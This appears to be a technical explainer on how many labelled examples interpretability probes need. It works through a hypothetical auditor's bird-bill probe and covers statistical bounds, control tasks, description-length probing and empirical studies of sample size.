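# How many labelled examples an interpretability result needs

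## What an explanation claims, and where labelled examples enter

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A network learns its settings from data, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside it will stand for. Researchers search those numbers for properties that people can name, and many of their methods need labelled examples, such as photographs marked as showing stripes or not. Labelling takes time and money, so it matters how many labels a result needs. The number depends on the claim, and papers often use nearly the same words for quite different claims.

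A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are that layer's *activations*. A *concept* is a property that people can name and label, such as "striped". An input that shows the concept is a *positive example*, and the share of positive examples in a pool of inputs is the *base rate*. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept from the activations. The researcher fits the probe on one set of labelled examples, the *training labels*, and tests it on a separate set, the *test labels*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

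### One probe from start to finish

Suppose an auditor has a model that names bird species from photographs and wants to know whether it represents "needle-shaped bill", the long thin beak of a hummingbird. The model is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), and updates each vector layer by layer using information from the others. In this model, each vector holds 768 numbers, so its activations are said to have a width of 768.

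The auditor is hypothetical, but her labels come from CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 312 visual attributes. The original labels mark 289 photographs as showing a needle-shaped bill, a base rate of about 2.5%. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) rechecked those 289 with a field guide and judged that 99 showed no visible needle-shaped bill, which leaves 190 positives.

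She first chooses a layer, such as the last one before the model's output, and averages the patch vectors there to get one vector of 768 numbers per photograph. She then builds a balanced set from all 190 positives and 190 randomly drawn negatives, because a classifier that always outputs "no" would be right more than 97% of the time on the raw pool. She sets aside 50 of each for testing, which leaves 280 photographs for training.

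Next she fits a linear classifier. For a photograph with activations **a** it computes

p = σ(**w** · **a** + b)

where **w** is a list of 768 weights, b is a single offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts these 769 numbers until p is high on the positive photographs and low on the negative ones. The bird model itself does not change. Since the probe has more adjustable numbers than training photographs, a perfect score on the training set would mean little, and she measures the probe only on the 100 photographs she held back. Suppose it gets 90 of them right.

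### What the labels can support

She now has an accuracy of 90%, which does not quite answer her question of whether the model "represents" a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the *estimand*, statisticians' term for the quantity that would answer the question if she could compute it exactly. An *estimator* is the procedure that approximates it from data. "Represents" could refer to at least four estimands that labelled photographs help to estimate. Each estimate would differ somewhat with a fresh sample of photographs, and this *sampling error* shrinks at a different rate for each estimand as the sample grows.

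The most modest claim is that the concept can be read from the layer. Testing it means estimating the probe's accuracy over all the photographs the auditor cares about. If the probe gets 90 out of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from roughly 83% to 94%. The training photographs add a second source of variation, because another 280 would have produced a different probe. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues deal with this by repeating every measurement five times on different balanced samples and averaging the results.

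Even a precise accuracy needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for language models, in which a simple probe for positive or negative sentiment, fitted to 300 film-review sentences, scored above chance on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar in a small network for handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An auditor who wants to attribute the 90% accuracy to the bird model's training therefore has to show that it is higher than the score from an untrained copy. This means estimating the difference between two accuracies, which takes more test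 labels than estimating one accuracy with the same precision.

The second claim is also about a difference, that the concept is easier to read from one layer, or one model, than from another. The layers of an ordinary image classifier never add information about the photograph. If Y is computed from X and Z from Y alone, then Z can carry no more information about X than Y does, in symbols I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The raw pixels therefore already contain all the information about the bill that any layer does, and the layers change its format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture would help a person who had to react to the lion quickly. When they probed ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for the 1,000 categories it was trained to tell apart, the probe's error fell from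 0.94 at the first of 16 successive blocks to 0.31 at the last.

A few dozen test images would be enough to tell those two blocks apart, but separating the second and third blocks, which had errors of 0.89 and 0.88, takes thousands. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) met the same problem when they compared two ways of turning sentences into vectors, BERT and an older method called GloVe. They tested which one let a probe better tell past from present tense. BERT did better, but with 1,024 test sentences the comparison lacked *statistical power*, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. With 4,096, it had enough. The number of labels needed for a comparison thus depends mostly on the size of the gap, which nobody knows before a pilot study, and if there is no gap, no number of labels will be enough.

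A third claim is about the weights themselves. Researchers often treat the vector **w**, which has 768 dimensions like the activations, as a *concept direction*, or concept activation vector (CAV), meaning a vector that stands for the concept. They may fit it against negatives that somebody has checked or against *random examples*, which are unlabelled images from a general pool. They then use it, for example, to rank photographs by how far they lie along it, or to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a step in that direction raises the model's output for the class. These uses depend on the direction, and accuracy is a poor guide to how well the labels have determined it. Two probes trained on different photographs can both score 90% and point in noticeably different directions, because many settings of 768 weights separate the same few hundred points. *The Dead Salmons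 of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification. The relevant error is the angle between the fitted direction and the one that unlimited data would give, and a sample large enough for the first claim can leave that angle wide.

For the fourth claim, the work runs in the reverse order. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to represent activations with a few active features out of many. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a description such as "needle-shaped bill". Researchers use labels only after this, to check the description. Joshi and colleagues note that such a check is evidence that the description predicts when the feature is active on inputs held back from the search.

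The auditor needs to estimate both the share of the feature's active photographs that show a needle-shaped bill and the share of needle-billed photographs on which the feature is active. The auditor can estimate the first by labelling photographs on which the feature is active. The second requires a sample of needle-billed photographs, whether or not the feature is active on them, and at a base rate of 2.5%, a thousand randomly drawn photographs contain about 25. For this claim, the number of needle-billed photographs therefore limits the result long before the total number of labelled photographs does.

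### Readable and used

An auditor usually also wants to know whether the bird model *uses* the shape of the bill when it names a species. No number of labels can settle this, because the model's later layers may not use what the probe detects. The model was finished before anyone trained the probe, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe's score describes the activations and leaves out the task the model was built for.

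Joshi and colleagues place the difference on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations (whether A and B go together), the middle rung covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the top rung covers counterfactuals (whether, in a particular case, B would have been different had A been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Their example is a language model that refuses certain requests. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but on their account this does not even justify saying "the model represents refusal here". By that standard, a probe cannot answer the auditor's question as she first put it.

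To climb a rung she has to interfere with the model while it runs. One way is to delete the concept direction from the activations. With **ŵ** as the direction scaled to length one, she replaces **a** by

**a** − (**a** · **ŵ**) **ŵ**

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. If the model now confuses hummingbirds with other small birds far more often than it does after she deletes a random direction, she has evidence that it relied on this one. She still needed labels to find **ŵ**, and the size of the effect has a sampling error of its own, over the photographs on which she tries the edit.

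Some experiments of this kind have found that a model uses what a probe reads, and others have found that it hardly does. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for the grammatical number of a verb's subject to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at sentences designed to test agreement, and they concluded that the probe had found something the model uses. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, removed what each probe had found, and repeated this until probes could recover little of the property. The model's ability to predict words hardly depended on some of the properties that probes could read very well. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses a property, and the auditor has to run the experiment for her own concept and model. The survey *Understanding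 AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the same view and reports that recent studies use interventions to validate directions that probes have found.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same output, so deleting one may change nothing because another takes over. If the auditor sees no effect, she can conclude only that this edit, at this layer, did not matter on these photographs, and bill shape may still play a part.

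### What counts as enough

With the claim fixed, "enough labels" has a definition. Write θ for the quantity the claim is about and θ̂ₙ for its estimate from n labelled examples. Then n is enough when

P(|θ̂ₙ − θ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the estimate falls within a tolerated error ε of the true value with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Zhu and colleagues start from a guarantee of this general form, a *generalization bound* from learning theory, which limits how far a probe fitted to n examples can fall short of the best probe of its kind. In their version, the limit shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the tolerated error takes four times as many labels.

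The auditor has to choose an ε that suits the claim. For a claim about readability, five percentage points may be enough. When she compares two layers, the error has to be small relative to the gap between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest half the difference seen in a pilot study, since the ranking cannot flip if each accuracy stays within that margin. For a claim about a direction, ε is an angle. The confidence level depends more on how serious a mistake would be, and many fields use 95%.

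The formula doesn't show that θ is defined for a particular population of inputs. A probe's accuracy on CUB's photographs and its accuracy on blurred pictures from a garden camera are different quantities, and labels from CUB estimate only the first, however many there are.

The labels checked in CUB are reassuring for building a clean training set, but estimating the base rate of needle-shaped bills would take many more. Besides the 289 supposed positives, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked roughly 300 photographs labelled as negative and found no needle-shaped bill among them. Zero errors in 300 is still consistent with as many as 1% of the negatives being wrong (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n). If 1% of CUB's 11,499 negatives were wrong, there would be about 115 overlooked needle-shaped bills, compared with 190 known ones.

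### Why the number was left to habit

For most of the history of probing, researchers chose their sample sizes without this kind of calculation. Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition was not well studied. A year later, Zhu and colleagues plotted the sizes of common probing datasets for language models and found a range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. This is partly because researchers tend to probe for properties already annotated in existing datasets, so the size of the dataset determines the sample size.

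De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe "unproven folk theories" about how much data probing requires, whether the labels must be of high quality, and whether one may reuse the data that trained the network. They cite researchers who studied game-playing programs and used vast amounts of data because they did not know how much they needed. Using that much data is practical when a computer can generate the labels, but much less so when a person has to label each image, and every new concept needs a new set of labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say their own experiments on image classifiers were the first to examine how such properties of the data affect concept probes. In those experiments, accuracy began to level off at around 200 training examples for concepts relevant to the network's task.

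## Why a probe can fit any labels when activations outnumber examples

A perfect training score means little for the auditor's probe, which has 769 adjustable numbers and 280 training photographs. This follows from a result that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965.

### Cover's count

Suppose somebody marks each of p points in N-dimensional space "yes" or "no". There are 2ᵖ ways to do this. A linear probe can fit a labelling perfectly if some flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the "yes" points on one side and all the "no" points on the other. Cover counted the labellings for which such a boundary exists. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, their number is

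C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The points have to be in *general position*, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Activations from different photographs normally meet this condition.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. For each separable labelling of the first p points, if one of its separating boundaries can run through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings produce two. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying the rule repeatedly produces the sum.

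The auditor's probe has an offset b, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. She can still use the formula if she appends a 1 to every activation vector, which turns the offset into one more weight and makes N equal to 769. Up to 769 points, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2ᵖ, so a linear probe can fit any labelling. At twice that number, 1,538 points, it can fit exactly half of all labellings. The fraction drops sharply around that point, from about 99% at 1,450 points to 6% at 1,600 and roughly 4 in 100,000 at 1,700.

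The auditor could therefore label each of 250 or 280 photographs by coin toss, and some setting of the weights would reproduce every label. Perfect training accuracy on so few images provides no evidence about bills. With a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, the same holds for any set of up to 4,097 examples.

Cover's result applies only to the points used for fitting. A probe that has memorised labels set by coin tosses will get about half of any new photographs right, so the 90 correct out of 100 held-back photographs are still evidence.

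### What a worst-case guarantee requires

Learning theory offers a way to connect the training score to accuracy on new photographs. The standard result is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound. It depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that a given kind of classifier can label in every possible way. For a linear probe with an offset, Cover's count gives d = 769 at width 768. One common version of the bound holds, with confidence 1 − δ, for every such probe at once:

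true error ≤ training error + √(2d ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, which must be at least d, and e is about 2.718. Ignoring the logarithm, the main term shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

To keep the two added terms below five percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 6.3 million labelled photographs at width 768 and about 33 million at width 4,096. Some of that comes from the constant and the logarithm. If she drops both and sets √(d/n) to 0.05, she still gets about 308,000 photographs at width 768, which is about 26 times the size of CUB, and about 1.6 million at width 4,096.

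These numbers are so large because the bound has to cover every arrangement of activations and labels, including ones in which the labels have nothing to do with the activations. (The bound that Zhu and colleagues use counts the values that the weights can take in a computer's memory, and it is also a worst-case guarantee.)

### Why far fewer labels can be enough

Concepts that a network has learnt are usually easier to separate than that. If photographs with needle-shaped bills lie far from those without, many different boundaries would do, and a small sample is enough to find a decent one. The distance from the boundary to the nearest training point is the *margin*. Let ρ be a margin that the auditor fixes in advance and r the length of the longest activation vector, with the appended 1 included. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

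true error ≤ m + 2(r/ρ)/√n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where m is the share of training photographs that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or closer to it than ρ. The width of the layer does not appear. If r is five times ρ, the auditor needs about 50,000 photographs to bring the added terms down to five points, whether the layer has 768 dimensions or 4,096.

That is less than a hundredth of the VC figure at width 768, but still far more than she has. With 280 photographs and the same margin, the bound allows an error of up to 67%, which is worse than guessing. If the margin were very wide, at half the length of the longest vector, and no photographs fell inside it, the limit would drop to about 31%. The 100 photographs she held back give a much tighter estimate of the error than either of these limits.

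*Regularisation* favours probes with wide margins, usually by adding a penalty λ‖**w**‖² to the training loss, where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector. A photograph with activations **a** lies at a distance of |**w** · **a** + b| / ‖**w**‖ from the boundary, so a probe that gives the same scores with a shorter weight vector has a wider margin. Coin-toss labels usually need a long weight vector, because the boundary has to run through narrow gaps between similar photographs with opposite labels. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents the probe from fitting them.

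The penalty is especially useful when activations vary mainly in a few directions. If vᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction, the *effective dimension* is the sum of vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ) over all directions. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is much larger than λ, and almost nothing if its variance is much smaller. Suppose 20 of the 768 directions have a variance of 1, the other 748 have a variance of 0.001, and λ is 0.1. The effective dimension is then about 26. Cover's theorem still applies here, but fitting arbitrary labels would take very large weights along the 748 weak directions.

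But if the network stores bill shape in one of the weak directions, the penalty suppresses that direction too, and the probe may miss the concept.

### Random labels as a control

A held-out test catches a probe that has memorised individual photographs, but it can miss one that has memorised something found in both the training and test sets, such as common words. A probe for parts of speech might learn to recognise the word "dog" and that it is usually a noun. It would then score well on new sentences containing that word, whether or not the network represents anything about grammar.

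Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. They then trained the same kind of probe on these control labels. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels.

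They tested it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech and nearly 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the control tags right, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right, but it also got 92.8% of the control tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. When they cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the real tags was 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Training on fewer sentences did improve it for parts of speech, which suggests that the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary ones.

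The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

Selectivity is the difference between two estimates, and Zhu and colleagues show that the limit on its error is twice as large as the limit for plain accuracy. The auditor would therefore need four times as many labels to get the same limit for selectivity.

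She also has to decide what in her photographs corresponds to words. Species is the obvious choice, since the model was trained to name species and its last layer probably makes them easy to tell apart. A probe could learn which species have needle-shaped bills without detecting the shape of the bill. For a control, she can assign each species one random "yes" or "no" and train a second probe to predict those labels from the same photographs.

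*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a simpler control, shuffling all the labels at random ten times and averaging the results. It reported 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error. With a 10% error on real labels and 50% on shuffled ones, the auditor would get 0.8. But if she shuffles the labels of unrelated photographs, the control probe will score close to chance on new photographs however much it has memorised. Shuffling is therefore useful for checking chance performance, but it is a poor test of whether the probe has memorised species.

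A more recent study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), uses two controls that account for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that detects only position should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes across two models beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

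The auditor could do the same by shuffling labels within each species. She would need photographs of the same species with and without a visible needle-shaped bill. Some of the 99 photographs that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues rejected might work.

Not every test has supported selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe got 74.48% of the control labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on real labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concluded that the problem was the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, so any success with them must come from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard baseline. A high score is easier to interpret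 than a low one, which leaves open whether the probe has only used a shortcut or the activations also encode the concept.

### Counting the bits

A second approach measures how hard it is to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations, in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a clear relation to the labels, a probe can use it to shorten the message.

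In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses her probe's predictions to encode the next block, where each label takes −log₂ q bits and q is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Alice has sent every label. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*.

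Sending the auditor's 280 yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 280 bits. Suppose she sends the first 35 that way, and her probe then typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on the next 35, 0.8 on the next 70 and 0.9 on the last 140. The total is about 35 + 18 + 23 + 21 = 97 bits. If the labels were coin tosses, the probe would learn nothing useful, and the total would stay at 280 bits or go higher, because a label takes more than one bit to send when the probe confidently predicts the wrong answer.

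Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and spends fewer bits on weights that need little precision. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online code gave these results, in thousands of bits (kbit):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
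|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, yet the arbitrary tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code showed a similar gap and also removed units that the probe didn't need. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the arbitrary tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight of them, but the arbitrary tags never had the shorter description length.

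Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment with parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on layer 1 of the trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word layer. The online code was 192 kbit long for the trained network and 294 kbit for the random one.

All of this evidence comes from one family of language models. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

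### Counting the labels needed for a fixed loss

Description length depends on how much data there is to send, so the amount of data can change which layer or network scores better. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with two artificial sets of activations. The first contains the answer directly but with random errors, so a probe does fairly well from the start and never improves. The second contains d bits that determine the answer exactly by a fixed rule. A suitable learner can work out the rule after seeing somewhat more than d examples. The first set therefore looks better with little data and the second with a lot.

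One proposal is to choose a target loss, ε, first. If L(n) is the average loss on new data after training on n examples, the *ε sample complexity* is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. A second measure, *surplus description length*, adds up how far the loss exceeds ε at each sample size until the loss reaches ε. If the data run out before then, both measures give a lower bound, such as "more than 280".

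They tested this on handwritten digits with three kinds of input: raw pixels, features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and features from a variational autoencoder that had learnt to compress the digits without labels. With 60 labelled digits, the probe on the autoencoder had the lowest loss (0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for pixels). With 31,936, it had the highest, at 0.13. They set a target loss of 0.1, which corresponds to giving the right digit a probability of about 90%. The probe on the photograph network reached the target with 3,395 labels and the probe on pixels with 31,936, but the probe on the autoencoder had still not reached it with that many.

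Probing ELMo's layers for parts of speech showed the same reversal. The best layer by description length was layer 0 with 461 examples and layer 1 with 474,838. A probe on layer 1 needed 237,967 examples to reach the target.

Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to answering the auditor's practical question, because its result is a number of labels. It also takes the most data, since she has to keep labelling until the probe reaches the target. The number also depends on the kind of probe and on ε. If she set the target at 95% accuracy, her present result would be "more than 280", and she could not yet say whether another layer needs fewer.

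### Whether to limit the probe at all

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour small probes, which many researchers already preferred. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this preference is a mistake and that researchers should always use the best-performing probe available.

They start from what they think probing is for, which is to estimate the mutual information I(T;R) between the labels T and the activations R. This is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower limit on it:

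I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss on new data, in bits)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. If the auditor's probe has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the layer carries at least 0.6 bits about the bill. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.3 bits, that lower bound rises to 0.7. Apart from sampling error, no probe can give an estimate above the true amount of information, so on this view restricting the probe's size only makes the estimate worse.

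Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but Hewitt and Liang's control always gives it the same tag, which makes the control unlike real language. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language also involves a good deal of it.

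The argument is sound if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But as the paper points out, under mild assumptions BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but not about BERT. Whitney and colleagues make a similar point with an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decipher it.

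Limited data also affected the paper's experiments. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT can't carry less information about parts of speech than those fixed vectors. But they estimated that BERT carried more information in only five of eleven languages, and 0.13 bits less in Turkish. They attribute the impossible results to the difficulty of training probes on finite data and call for future work on how easily a probe can extract information.

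In reply, Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020). A probe's loss equals H(T) − I(T;R), the entropy of the labels minus the information the activations carry about them, plus a term for how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions. One probe can therefore have a lower loss than another because its activations carry more information or because it has learnt the task better, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone. This does not show that a smaller probe measures information more accurately.

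Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control labels and Pimentel and colleagues' controls are nearly equivalent in theory. They report that the two agree closely in practice, but their evidence for this is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two measures were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz consider these correlations high because switching between accuracy and loss within either method produced correlations just as low.

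Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), on the other side of the dispute, gave a fuller answer in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They replaced mutual information with a quantity that depends on how many labelled examples the probe has seen. This quantity starts at zero and approaches ordinary mutual information only if the data are unlimited and the probe can represent the true relation. Before it reaches that limit, processing the input can make more information available, and extra information can hurt. When labels were very scarce, probes on BERT's wide activations overfitted and did worse than a categorical distribution, a table of probabilities that uses no activations.

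## How many labels a probe needs for training

Worst-case guarantees require tens of thousands to millions of labelled photographs, and the auditor has 280. But when researchers train probes on sets of different sizes, they often find that a few hundred labels are enough. Depending on the concept and model, a probe may stop improving before 100 examples or still be improving at 100,000.

### Eight image classifiers

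De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues ran the most direct test on image models, using eight trained classifiers. One was a vision transformer for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Four other networks classified clothes, scenes, CUB's bird species and traffic signs respectively, and three small networks classified computer-drawn trains. For each dataset, the researchers chose ten or eleven concepts, such as "furry", "striped" or "needle-shaped bill".

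They also tried five kinds of probe: two linear ones (logistic regression and ridge classification), a collection of decision trees, a neural network with ten hidden units, and a "mapping network", which searches several layers of the model for a small set of units to read. All training and test sets were balanced, and each result is an average over five repetitions. They set aside a quarter of each training set for validation, such as deciding when to stop training, so "200 training images" means about 150 for fitting the probe and 50 for validation.

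Probe accuracy on concepts relevant to the network's task began to level off at around 200 training images. With 250 images, about 0.8% of the number used to train the networks themselves, the probes averaged 97.3% of the highest accuracy measured. Irrelevant concepts seemed to need more images, and accuracy on them ended up much lower. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to training, which does little to make a network keep information that its task doesn't require.

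They count a concept as relevant if it could ever help to identify the class. A yellow belly is relevant to naming birds because all hooded warblers have one. They had formal descriptions of the classes only for the traffic signs and the trains, and they treated every concept in the other four datasets as relevant. The comparison with irrelevant concepts therefore comes from those two datasets, which used small networks trained from scratch. A large model pretrained on varied photographs may keep more information that it doesn't need.

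The regularised probes did better on average. With the largest training sets, the mapping network was significantly more accurate than the other probes on seven of the eight classifiers. Ridge classification improved the least between 500 and 1,000 images.

A wider layer gives a probe more weights to set, so larger networks may need more labels. To test the effect of size, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues rescaled the traffic-sign and train networks, keeping only versions whose accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Probes on the largest versions were 1.8% more accurate on average, and shrinking the train networks reduced probe accuracy by 3.9%. Every probe was trained on 500 images, so the experiment shows that greater size did no harm at that number, but not how the number of labels needed changes with size.

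The bird model may already have seen the auditor's photographs during its own training. If its activations differ for familiar images, a probe trained on them might fail on new ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues varied the share of the probe's training images that came from the network's own training set, up to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed, and the slight downward slope (−0.0041) was not significantly different from zero. This result also comes only from the traffic signs and trains. If it holds for birds, the auditor can train her probe on photographs the model has seen, which matters when only 190 positives exist. She should still test it on photographs that are new to both the model and the probe.

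### How far the figure of 250 carries

The 97.3% is a share of the best accuracy measured, not an accuracy itself. If the best accuracy was 90%, the probe trained on 250 images would get 87.6%, making 12.4 mistakes per 100 images where the best probe makes 10. Random guessing gets 50% on a balanced set, so it would reach 56% of the best accuracy.

More labels might also raise accuracy above the best measured value. The largest training sets had 1,000 images, and those for ImageNet and CUB were smaller because there weren't enough positive examples. For "needle-shaped bill", the largest possible training set is the auditor's 280 images, so a probe trained on 250 was almost certain to come close to the best measured accuracy. The test sets for ImageNet and CUB had only 100 images each, so any single accuracy could be off by several points.

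*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six language models to predict when a model needs an external tool. With 225 training examples, the probes reached 95.5% to 97.7% of the AUROC they had with all 900 (guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5). But they ranked a negative above a positive 21% to 65% more often than with 900. Going from 450 to 900 examples raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.020, so whether 450 was enough depends on whether a gain of that size matters.

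Probes for other tasks stop improving at different numbers of labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes that predict which of two answers people prefer stopped improving after about 500 examples. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite images, found that performance fell in every setup when only 30% of the training labels remained, but it fell less for linear probes on pretrained vision models than for a network trained from scratch.

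### Larger models and harder tasks

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) covered a much wider range, from 32 labels to a million. They probed 20 language models for properties such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. On several public datasets, probes were nearly perfect with 32 labels, and in many such datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. Wu and Wei therefore built their own data from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, a pair might contain the same sentence about a soldier, once with the right branch of the military and once with the wrong one.

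They found that the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly follows

E(n) = F + (0.5 − F) × n₀ / (n + n₀)

where n is the number of training labels, F is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and 0.5 is the error from guessing. At n = n₀, the probe has covered half the distance from guessing to its floor.

For true and false statements, n₀ was 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 on the largest (72 billion). With 250 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.73 on the large model and 0.51 on the small one, which is barely better than guessing. Covering 95% of the distance takes 19 times n₀, or about 4,600 labels for the large model and 156,000 for the small one.

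The number of labels a probe needed depended on the model's family as well as its size. At the same size, probes on Qwen2.5 models needed more than eight times as many labels as probes on the newer Qwen3.5 models.

These figures are for a large probe that reads every layer at every token and has 100,352 weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. Wu and Wei also tried a linear probe with 3,584 weights that reads one layer at the end of the text. This smaller probe came close to its own floor with fewer labels and is the better choice with a few hundred, but the large probe did better once labels were plentiful. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the large probe overtook the smaller one at about 9,100 labels.

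Bounds based on VC dimension rise with layer width, which suggests that larger models should need more labels. Wu and Wei found that larger models needed fewer, probably because more capable models separate true statements from false ones more clearly, and this matters more than the extra weights. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues varied the size of their networks while keeping the networks' accuracy nearly constant, which may be why they saw a much smaller effect.

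### Concepts that cover many kinds of example

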